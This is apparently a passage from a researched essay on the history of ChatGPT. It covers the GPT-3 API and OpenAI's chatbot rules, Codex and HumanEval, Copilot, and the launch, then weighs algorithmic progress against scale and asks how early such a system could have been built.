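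Withholding GPT-2 also did little to stop others from building similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained its larger GPT-2-style model.

Outsiders soon built tools with the smaller versions of GPT-2. In May Adam King opened Talk to Transformer, a web page where people could try them. In July the program DeepTabNine used GPT-2 to complete programmers' code. These small projects were early versions of what OpenAI later offered with ChatGPT and Codex.

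### GPT-3 as a paid service

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's parameters. On 11 June 2020 it opened an application programming interface (API), which let developers' programs send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's continuation. Developers could put a few examples of a task in the prompt or have OpenAI train the model further on a larger set.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this arrangement. The API would bring in money for research, few companies could afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. It could not do that with GPT-2, because people who had downloaded the parameters could keep them.

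The API started as a private beta, free for the first two months. Companies including Reddit, the study site Quizlet and the chatbot maker Replika tried it before the launch, according to VentureBeat. Later in 2020 OpenAI reported tens of thousands of applications for access and licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products.

By March 2021 more than 300 applications used GPT-3 for search, conversation and writing, and the API was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). At about four tokens for every three words, that is 6 billion tokens a day, so in 50 days the API would have generated as much text as GPT-3 processed in training.

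The API's engineering team had about six people when Evan Morikawa took it over in January 2021, according to an interview with him in *Inside OpenAI* (Gergely, 2023). Almost everyone else at OpenAI was a researcher. By the summer of 2022 the team had grown to about 30 engineers and also ran services for Codex and the image generator DALL·E 2.

OpenAI ended the API's waiting list on 18 November 2021, so developers in supported countries could start using it at once. OpenAI (2021) credited this to better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely, a free content filter, and its reviews of applications before they went live. It had also improved the Playground, a web page for trying out prompts.

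The API thus gave OpenAI practice in running a model for outsiders, and a supply of real requests, which it used to train InstructGPT.

### Rules against open-ended chatbots

A developer who wanted to offer an application to the public first had to pass a review. Among other things, OpenAI asked who the users would be, how the developer would deal with misuse, and how open-ended the application was. It considered an application especially easy to misuse if it let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Developers could reduce the risk by limiting the topics or the length of the output, or by having a person check the output.

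A general chatbot is about as open-ended as an application can be. The forum thread *Safety guidance* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which said the company did not encourage chatbots for social conversation but occasionally approved them if they had "extremely strong controls" on their topics and were not meant as companions. An undated answer on the same forum, under the heading *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?*, is a plain no, because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it, or ask it for medical or legal advice.

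Some developers found the rules arbitrary. One complained in the thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* that a rule change had disallowed their half-finished application. Another developer in the thread had seen the danger first-hand. Without the content filter turned on, their general-knowledge chatbot gave good advice on what to see in Hawaii, but answered no when they asked whether a certain racist word was racist.

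The best-known conflict was over Project December, a chatbot service that the game designer Jason Rohrer built with GPT-3. He created a friendly chatbot called Samantha and let other people design their own. One man made a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. NDTV reports that OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict the service or close it, and to add an automated monitoring tool. He refused to add the tool, and OpenAI ended his access in 2021.

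OpenAI relaxed its review process only shortly before it released ChatGPT. Most of the dates below come from the list of changes in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | OpenAI makes clear that it does not allow programs that write tweets or Instagram posts |
| November 2021 | The waiting list ends, but the review of applications stays |
| 25 October 2022 | Developers still submit their applications but no longer wait for approval |
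| 9 November 2022 | Developers no longer have to register their applications |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

These rules had a reasonable basis, since GPT-3 made things up and could be offensive. They also made it hard for OpenAI's customers to find out whether the public wanted a general chatbot.

### Codex and the HumanEval test

OpenAI's researchers noticed early on that GPT-3 could write simple programs, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. This led Chen, Tworek and colleagues to fine-tune GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on code. They called the result Codex and described it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and kept 159 gigabytes after filtering.

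GPT-3's tokens suited ordinary prose better than code, which contains long runs of spaces. Adding tokens for these runs cut the number of tokens by about 30 percent. The largest Codex was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the extra training took

6 × (1.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10¹¹) = 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

or about 2 percent of GPT-3's training compute. Starting from a GPT model made training faster, but surprisingly the final result was no better than when the researchers started from random parameters. They suspected that there was simply so much code that the earlier training on prose no longer mattered.

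To test Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 small programming problems, a collection called HumanEval. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, as in this invented example:

```
def count_long(words, n):
    """Return how many strings in words have more than n letters.
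    >>> count_long(["sea", "river", "lake"], 3)
    2
    """
```

The model writes the rest. A correct solution is `return sum(len(w) > n for w in words)`. If the model writes `>=` instead of `>`, the function also counts "sea" and returns 3. A measure of textual overlap such as BLEU would give this wrong answer a high score, since it differs from the correct one by a single character. HumanEval instead runs each answer against a set of tests, 7.7 per problem on average, and counts it as correct only if it passes them all.

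The score is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, the researchers have the model write n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. Suppose the model writes five answers and two are correct. There are ten ways to choose two of the five, and in three of them both answers are wrong, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Pass@1 is just the share of correct answers, 0.4. Treating the two attempts as independent draws with a success rate of 0.4 would give 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. That shortcut tends to come out too low, especially with few answers, so Chen and colleagues used the exact formula with 200 answers per problem. The final score is the average over all 164 problems.

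| Model | Parameters | pass@1, percent | pass@100, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 12 billion | 0 | – |
| Tabnine, largest free model | – | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6 | 27.7 |
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2 | 36.3 |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8 | 72.3 |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7 | 77.5 |
| code-davinci-002, a later Codex model in the API | – | 47.0 | 92.1 |

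The last row comes from *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023). The GPT-3 model in the table had only 12 billion parameters, so its score of zero doesn't show how the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 would have done. Still, a Codex model a thousandth the size of that smaller GPT-3 got 2 percent right. GPT-J, a public model whose training text was 8 percent code, did about as well as a Codex model with a twentieth as many parameters. For this task, the right training data could make up for a very large difference in size.

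Larger models still did better when trained on suitable data, and the loss on code fell by about 9 percent with each doubling of parameters. The kind of code also mattered. Codex-S was trained further on about 50,000 problems with tested solutions, 10,000 of them from programming contests and job-interview sites, which raised pass@1 by 9 points.

Codex did worse as instructions grew longer. When Chen and colleagues chained simple steps together, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character, each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. Asked to add 3 to one variable, subtract 4 from two others and return the product of all four, Codex left out one of the subtractions and multiplied only two of the numbers. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had taken one introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex.

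Codex also imitated the code it was given, including its mistakes. If that code had subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt asked for correct code, and the effect grew with model size. GPT-3 had the same weakness when it responded to a request with more requests.

### Copilot and the cost of a wrong suggestion

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, opened a preview of Copilot in June 2021 and began charging for it in June 2022. Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and it ran on a separate version of Codex made for the product.

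Code completion was already popular. Chen and colleagues describe Tabnine as a leading product, although its largest free model solved less than 3 percent of the HumanEval problems on the first try. Finishing a line is easier than writing a whole function, so the test understates how useful such a tool is. Tabnine's success also suggests that programmers will tolerate many bad completions.

A rough calculation shows why. If reading a suggestion takes 3 seconds, a good one saves 30 seconds of typing, and the programmer ignores the others and keeps typing, the tool saves time when more than one suggestion in ten is good.

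Errors that the programmer misses take up more time. If one suggestion in a hundred contains a hidden bug that takes ten minutes to find, these bugs add 6 seconds per suggestion on average, and the share of good suggestions needed rises to 30 percent. An experienced programmer catches many bugs by reading the code, and others show up when the program runs. Chen and colleagues worried more about beginners, who might accept code that looked right but wasn't, and they warned that Codex could suggest insecure code.

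A general chatbot has no such built-in check. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects probably doesn't know them and may have no quick way to test the answer. Copilot therefore showed that an unreliable model could be a useful product, but mainly for people able to judge its output.

### How the chat assistant came about

John Schulman told Patel that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a model that answered questions with the help of a search engine. People usually want to ask follow-up questions, and the model sometimes needs to ask what they meant, so after the first version it was clear to his team that the next one should hold a conversation.

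OpenAI's team built the assistant on GPT-3.5, a base model that finished training in early 2022. The model was good at language and code, and the team was soon excited by how well it could help with programming. The assistant could browse the web at first, but the team later gave this less attention because the model could already answer so much without it. They let friends and family use the assistant and considered releasing it to the public.

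According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), the team also chose a chatbot because it thought dialogue would suit reinforcement learning, since constant feedback from people would indicate when the model had done well. But the first testers were not enthusiastic. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they didn't know what to talk to the chatbot about. For a while OpenAI tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions instead, but it lacked the right training data.

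In the summer of 2022 OpenAI also started to build a product. Morikawa told Gergely that a few engineers, designers and researchers took over a room with Brockman and quickly tried one idea after another. Their code and computers were separate from the API's.

GPT-4 finished training in August. Schulman said everyone was excited by the first versions tuned to follow instructions, and people forgot about the chat assistant for a while. GPT-4 sometimes gave amazing answers, but it also made things up and could be "pretty unhinged", so it wasn't ready for the public. His team kept working on chat and eventually combined its dialogue data with the instruction-following data. The chat versions were easier to use and more accurate about what they couldn't do.

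Schulman attributes the interruption to excitement about GPT-4, and Brockman attributes it to lukewarm feedback from testers. Both could be true, and in either case the delay had little to do with technology. OpenAI had the base model for most of the year but was not convinced that anyone wanted a chatbot.

### The launch

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT free of charge to anyone who signed up. That day MIT Technology Review (2022) reported that the company wanted people to try the demo and tell it what didn't work. Teven Le Scao, one of the leaders of the BLOOM project, told the magazine that human feedback would not solve the problem of factual errors and that models needed to be able to look things up. OpenAI added a browsing feature to ChatGPT the following year.

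OpenAI's leaders expected little from ChatGPT. Brockman told Kahn that he hadn't known whether it would work, and Kahn describes the release as almost a last resort. Brockman recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026) that OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to test ChatGPT. Its older model looked so bad to the staff next to GPT-4 that he couldn't imagine anyone wanting it. He saw the launch mainly as practice in running a public service before GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

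The practice motive may be clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, because Brockman didn't mention it to Kahn in January 2023. The low expectations are easier to believe, since a company that expected a million users in a week would have prepared for them. Brockman says every system he could think of broke, including the login page, and engineers had to move faster programs for running the model from research into the public service.

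Kahn reports that more than a million people used ChatGPT within five days of its release. DALL·E 2 was OpenAI's first product to attract a mass audience, but most of its users had to wait for access. It started with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users and took several months to reach 1.5 million, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Gergely puts ChatGPT at 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Sam Altman, who had expected ChatGPT to get about a tenth of the attention it did, announced in November 2023 that it had 100 million weekly users.

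ChatGPT's popularity was expensive for OpenAI. Altman put the computing cost at "single-digit cents" per interaction. If 100 million people each have ten interactions a month at an assumed 3 cents, the bill is $30 million a month. OpenAI had projected just under $30 million in revenue for all of 2022, and about $545 million in expenses, according to documents Kahn saw.

OpenAI was also raising money at the time, and Kahn notes that a cynic might link this to the release date. OpenAI says the timing was a coincidence. Investors did become more eager afterwards, but OpenAI had doubted the chatbot would work, so it probably didn't plan the launch to impress them.

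### What was new in ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reports that OpenAI added conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. The table compares ChatGPT with what a developer could get from the API shortly before its release.

| | API, early November 2022 | ChatGPT |
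|---|---|---|
| Training | Instructions and human feedback | The same, plus dialogue data |
| Conversation | The developer's program had to send the earlier messages again each time | Built in |
| Price | Paid | Free |
| How to use it | Through a program, or a web page for testing prompts | Through a web page with a chat box |
| General conversation | Discouraged in customers' products | The purpose of the product |

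Of these differences, only the dialogue data required new research. A programmer could write the chat page in a few days, and the Playground already let people type prompts into a web page. Free access needed money for computing and a company willing to take the risk.

It's hard to tell how much each change contributed to ChatGPT's success, because OpenAI made them all at once. The paid testers had a better model and a chat format but didn't know what to do with them, which suggests that those two changes were not enough. In the first 24 hours after the public launch, people used ChatGPT to debug programs, write a Seinfeld script, create a cookie recipe and do their homework. Many posted the results online, where others could see what it was good for. A group of 200 testers could hardly have come up with so many ideas.

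### Ten months in the API

Altman has said that the model for ChatGPT had been in the API for about ten months before OpenAI made ChatGPT. He believed that people wanted to talk to such models. He says OpenAI kept trying to get developers to build a chatbot, but "people wouldn't quite do it", and OpenAI eventually built one itself.

Ten months before the launch was the end of January 2022, when, by Schulman's account, GPT-3.5 had only just finished training. Altman's figure fits that model only if OpenAI offered it to customers almost immediately. He may have meant InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented that January, but that was a tuned version of the older GPT-3. He also gave the figure loosely, as "10 months or something".

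Altman and Schulman differ more over how much work was left. Altman says the pieces had been there for a while. Schulman told Patel that the closest thing outsiders could use was another instruction-following model, which OpenAI released only a little before ChatGPT. He said it would have been "decently close" with a chat page on top. It was good at writing and poetry but worse at getting facts right and knowing its own limits. Before that model's release, an outsider would have had to fine-tune GPT-3.5 in several rounds, and Schulman couldn't remember whether OpenAI's customers had been able to fine-tune GPT-3.5.

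Schulman's account is more convincing on this point because he led the work and describes what each model lacked. Altman is probably right that a developer could have built a weaker chatbot earlier in 2022, but his explanation for why nobody did leaves out OpenAI's own rules. Rohrer put a GPT-3 chatbot online in 2020, and OpenAI made him choose between restricting it and closing it. His chatbots were companions rather than assistants, so they don't show that he would have built ChatGPT. Still, until late October 2022, a developer needed OpenAI's approval to release a general assistant, and was unlikely to get it unless the assistant kept to a few topics.

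## How much came from new ideas and how much from scale

To put ideas and scale on a common measure, researchers estimate how much compute an idea saves. Its compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same performance:

gain = C(old) / C(new)

If the old method needs 10²⁰ operations and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 5.

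The 2017 translation results show how much the answer depends on which older method the transformer is compared with. The transformer also scored higher than the older system in every row below, so the true gain is at least as large as the ratio.

| Transformer | Older system | Training compute, old / new | Gain, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, German | ConvS2S | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ / 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3 |
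| Base, German | Mixture of experts | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ / 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 6 |
| Base, German | ConvS2S ensemble | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ / 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Big, French | Mixture of experts | 1.2 × 10²⁰ / 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 |
| Big, French | ConvS2S ensemble | 1.2 × 10²¹ / 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 52 |

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate that the transformer improved compute efficiency by 20 to 50 times. They based this on the two comparisons with ensembles, although they describe the German one as French. An ensemble took eight times the compute of a single ConvS2S model for about one extra BLEU point, so comparing against ensembles inflates the transformer's gain. Compared with single models, the gain was at least 3 to 6 times.

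### The estimate of 22,000

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the combined gain from all improvements in pretraining. They gathered results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Their data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training text, publication date and loss on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank.

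They then changed the Chinchilla formula so that parameters and tokens become more valuable every year:

L = A / (N × gᵗ)^α + B / (D × hᵗ)^β

Here t is time in years, and g and h are the yearly improvements in the use of parameters and text. If h were 2, a model trained on 1 billion tokens would do as well as one trained on 2 billion a year earlier. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest.

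In the revised paper, Ho and colleagues combine several versions of their analysis and estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 7.5 months, with a 95 percent interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. At that rate, the compute needed would halve 14.4 times in the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a gain of about 22,000-fold. The researchers call this a naive extrapolation, and they saw no gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. At the slow end of the interval, the gain would be only 28-fold.

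Training compute grew about a million-fold over the period, by their estimate. That is about 58 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same.

For pairs of models, they also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the improvement from one model to the other among its causes. The method adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each.

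| From | To | More parameters | More text | Better use of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | Transformer, 2018 | 48% | 21% | 32% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 83% | 0% | 18% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

The last column combines the effects of better algorithms and better text because the formula can't separate them. By this estimate, more than 90 percent of the improvement from the 2018 transformer to GPT-3 came from scale. However, the formula spreads progress evenly over the years, so it understates a sudden advance such as the transformer in the year it happened and overstates progress in the years around it. Ho and colleagues present the percentages as illustrations only.

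### The transformer's share

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" isolates the transformer's contribution by adding a term to its formula that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same percentage. The figure to use is from the revised version of the paper, which gives a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 (90 percent interval 4.3 to 34.5), or about 23 percent of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. The first version gave 7.2, or about 20 percent.

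Both versions also mention a 61-fold gain, but that figure comes from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, not from their own estimates. The study compared the 2017 transformer with a 2014 system on English-French translation.

The change lowered the loss by only about 5 percent, but the gain is 9.6 because loss falls very slowly with compute in the fitted formula, so matching even a small improvement by scaling takes much more compute. An error in the slope would therefore greatly change the result.

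Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, suspects such an error. Laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods use less data, for example, the fit will underestimate the value of data and overestimate yearly progress. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got 0.04, so Whitfill's first guess is that they overstated the yearly rate about ninefold. If the whole rate were overstated by that much, the gain over nine years would shrink from 22,000-fold to about threefold, less than Ho and colleagues credit to the transformer alone. Whitfill says the exponents could differ for many other reasons and the bias could also go the other way.

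### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
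|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each part of a layer | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position signals | Sine and cosine signals | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside the small network | GELU, an earlier function | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The 2017 schedule | Under 1.05 |

The first change resembles the one OpenAI made in GPT-2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from an LSTM to an early transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9-fold.

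They suggest that the parts of a modern design suit one another, so an old part does more harm there than it did in the model it came from. Adam, for instance, helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers. Undoing four changes together made the model worse by a factor of only 1.33, although multiplying their separate effects had given 3.55. Estimates that multiply separate gains can therefore be far too high.

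Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts layers, better datasets and better tokens brings the total to about 76, but 22,000 is still about 290 times larger.

### A gain that depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues found a possible explanation when they trained both designs at many sizes. These are their fitted curves for the loss at compute C:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Early transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 / C^0.089

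The transformer's loss falls faster. To keep up with a transformer that gets ten times the compute, an LSTM needs about 21 times as much, so the compute-equivalent gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget:

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
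| From the 2020 scaling law to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at any size | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 | 100% |

The 352 and Ho and colleagues' 9.6 measure slightly different things. The 352 comes from comparing a transformer with a plain LSTM at one large compute budget, using a method that allows the advantage to grow with compute. Ho and colleagues compared transformers with a mixture of older designs and assumed that the percentage advantage in loss is the same at every size.

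A gain that grows with compute makes it harder to separate ideas from scale. The curves give these losses for two budgets within the range of the experiments:

| | 10¹⁵ operations | 10¹⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.82 | 4.78 |
| Early transformer | 5.36 | 4.20 |

Going from the small LSTM to the large transformer lowers the loss by 1.62. The switch to the transformer accounts for 0.46 of this if it comes before the extra compute and 0.58 if it comes after, and the extra compute accounts for the rest. Shapley values average the two orderings and attribute 32 percent of the reduction to the new idea, the transformer, but this is a convention for dividing a joint effect.

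The problem is worse when the gain is measured in compute. Training compute grew about 4,500-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3. If the curves hold that far, that growth alone made the transformer's advantage over an LSTM about 16 times larger, although the attention mechanism had barely changed. Similarly, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that if developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models, the method of Ho and colleagues would still show years of steady algorithmic progress.

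Such progress can even disappear when the baseline changes. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' gain over LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

### How far to trust the curves

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, and GPT-3 took 24 times the 2023 budget. Extrapolating this far makes the estimated gain very sensitive to small errors in the slopes. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller and the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860.

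The LSTM may also have been too weak, because Gundlach and colleagues used a plain network with one layer. They found little earlier research on scaling LSTMs and admit that more thorough tuning might improve its curve. In 2018, Chen, Firat and colleagues tested an improved LSTM that translated at least as well as the big transformer, with fewer operations per sentence. At the big transformer's compute, Gundlach's curves would imply that the transformer had a gain of about 175 times over the LSTM. Translation is a different task, but the large gap between the two results suggests that some of the gain credited to the transformer comes from techniques that an LSTM can also use.

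The two totals also cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues treat 22,000 as the gain from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023. The gain over all 11 years would be about 93,000 at the yearly rate of 2.83 that Gundlach and colleagues quote for the earlier study. A gain of 93,000 is 28 times their own total, rather than the 6.5 times they report, so their reconstruction explains less than it seems to.

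Some outside evidence also suggests that progress was slow at small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition that began in 2024, programmers train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as they can. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the Gundlach study, finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year in the speedrun, and the study's results imply nearly the same rate at 10¹⁸ operations. But the speedrun mostly covers later years. Applied to 2019 to 2023, its rate implies a 6.8-fold gain, while the study's experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, so the experiments may have missed some improvements.

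The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but weak evidence for the figure of 352, which relies on a long extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that they "show conclusively" that past algorithmic progress has mainly favoured large models. Records of real models can't yet settle whether gains depend on scale, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had too few comparable ones to test this.

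### Dates and lags for each step

The table applies the labels idea, engineering and scale to the main steps. "Public use" means people outside research could use a product or web page built on the step, and "by" means an earlier product or page may have existed.

| Step | Idea | First convincing result | Public use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2014 | 2014, translation | 2016, Google Translate | Idea |
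| Generative pretraining | 2015 | June 2018, GPT-1 | By May 2019, Talk to Transformer | Idea |
| A network built on attention alone | June 2017 | June 2017, translation | By May 2019, Talk to Transformer | Idea |
| RLHF with deep networks | June 2017 | September 2020, summaries | 2022, OpenAI's API | Idea |
| Tasks from the prompt alone | June 2018, side experiment with GPT-1 | May 2020, GPT-3 | June 2020, OpenAI's API | Scale |
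| Many tasks phrased as requests | June 2018, Natural Language Decathlon | September 2021, FLAN | By November 2021, OpenAI's API | Idea |
| Dividing large models among chips | 2018 | September 2019, Megatron-LM | June 2020, through GPT-3 | Engineering |
| General chat assistant | January 2020, Meena | November 2022, ChatGPT | November 2022, ChatGPT | Engineering |

Some of these classifications are debatable. RLHF began as a new idea, but most of the later work on it was engineering to get good labels. GPT-3's ability to work from a prompt counts as scale because smaller versions with the same design and training text did much worse. The idea of instruction tuning could also date from Natural Instructions in April 2021.

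The lag to ChatGPT depends on which date starts the count:

| Step | Years from idea to ChatGPT | Years from first convincing result to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 8 | 8 |
| Generative pretraining | 7 | 4.5 |
| A network built on attention alone | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| RLHF with deep networks | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Tasks from the prompt alone | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Many tasks phrased as requests | 4.5 | 1.2 |
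| Dividing large models among chips | 4 | 3.2 |
| General chat assistant | 2.8 | 0 |

The median is 5 years from the idea but just under 3 from the first convincing result. RLHF and instruction tuning each took more than three years to get from the idea to that result. Someone could use the first column to argue that good ideas take long to become products, or the second to argue that companies act quickly on results.

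### Tuning and usability

None of these efficiency estimates covers what happened to a model after pretraining. Ho and colleagues excluded it on purpose, and Gundlach and colleagues note that instruction tuning makes a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient.

The compute-equivalent gain from the tuning that produced InstructGPT depends on how performance is measured. Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which had 135 times as many parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. Measured by labellers' preferences on customers' requests, the gain was therefore more than 135. Measured by loss on Wikipedia articles, it was probably close to 1, meaning little or no improvement, since tuning did not aim to improve the prediction of ordinary text. Neither figure is a general measure of quality.

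The figures can leave out engineering in the same way. Dividing a model among chips doesn't reduce the number of operations needed to train it, but OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3 without doing so. The chat page didn't change the model, so its gain is exactly 1.

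## The earliest date a ChatGPT-like system could have been built

The claim that someone could have built ChatGPT years earlier can refer to any of three dates. The hardware date is when existing computers could first have trained such a system, given today's knowledge. The budget date is when a laboratory could also have paid for it. The attempt date is when people without hindsight would have tried. The hardware date may be as early as 2007, while the attempt date is only months before ChatGPT's actual release.

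### BlueGene/L in 2005

The blogger Dynomight argues that a supercomputer could have trained GPT-2 in 2005. IBM built BlueGene/L for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, at a cost of $290 million. It was the fastest computer in the world from 2004 to 2008. By November 2005 it could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If GPT-2 took 10²¹ operations, the training time is

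10²¹ / (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds

or about 41 days.

Dynomight chose a round number among four estimates of GPT-2's training compute, which range from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. The lowest estimate assumes a single pass through the training text. Even at the highest estimate, BlueGene/L would have needed only 103 days to train GPT-2.

The assumption that training would have used the machine's full speed is more doubtful. Shoeybi and colleagues reached 30 percent of peak speed when they trained a GPT-2-style model on a single V100. At 30 percent of its peak speed, BlueGene/L would have needed 138 days.

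Even that may be optimistic, because BlueGene/L got its speed from about 130,000 slow processors. GPT-2's parameters, gradients and optimiser take up 24 GB, far less than the machine's total memory but far more than each processor's share. Shoeybi and colleagues used batches of 512 texts, which allow at most 512 copies of the model, so to use all the processors, programmers would have had to spread each copy over about 250 of them. In the Nvidia experiments, with only eight GPUs per copy, each GPU already lost about a quarter of its speed.

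A search company could have supplied enough text, though one of Dynomight's readers doubted that there was enough in 2005. OpenAI's way of choosing web pages would not have worked, because it relied on Reddit, which opened only that year. But *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a family of models from Meta, cites a 2007 translation system with an n-gram model built from 2 trillion tokens, about 200 times as much text as GPT-2 had.

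GPT-2 was not a useful assistant, however. The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of pretraining, is a better target because labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's. The table also includes a model with 13 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens.

| Model | Operations | BlueGene/L at full speed | At 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10²¹ | 41 days | 138 days |
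| 1.3 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 97 days | 322 days |
| 13 billion parameters | 7.8 × 10²² | 9 years | 29 years |

A team with today's knowledge and sole use of the world's fastest computer might therefore have trained a small assistant by about 2007. Offering the assistant to the public would have occupied the machine again. A 200-token answer takes about 5 × 10¹¹ operations, so BlueGene/L, running at 30 percent of its speed, could have written about 14 million answers a day. If the machine lasted four years, its purchase price alone would be 1.4 cents per answer. That is close to what OpenAI paid per answer to run ChatGPT, but for a much less knowledgeable model.

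Training the 13-billion-parameter model was not feasible in 2005. By 2012 the same laboratory had the Sequoia supercomputer, with a peak of about 20 petaflops (20 million billion operations per second). At 30 percent of that peak, training would have taken 150 days.

### Schulman's estimate for 2018

In a December 2025 interview, John Schulman said that, with full hindsight, a few people could have built a more capable system, at the level of GPT-3.5, "back in 2018 or 2019". The quotation comes from TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a secondary summary that names the wrong interviewer, so the wording may not be exact.

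TeamDay concludes that the barrier was insight, not resources, but Schulman's example does not support so strong a conclusion. He mentioned nanoGPT, a program one person wrote for training GPT-style models on a single machine. It shows how little code such a model needs, but a model at the level of GPT-3.5 still needs a great deal of computing power.

LLaMA-13B, one of the models in the 2023 paper, allows a rough check. It has 13 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 1 trillion tokens, so it took

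6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10¹²) = 7.8 × 10²² FLOP

At 30 percent of its peak of 125 trillion operations per second, a V100 performs 3.75 × 10¹³. With 1,000 of them, training takes

7.8 × 10²² / (1,000 × 3.75 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.1 million seconds

or about 24 days. One machine with eight V100s would have needed more than eight years.

The 30 percent figure comes from a single chip, and each chip runs slower when it works with others. The costs below assume a 2018 cloud price of $3 per V100-hour.

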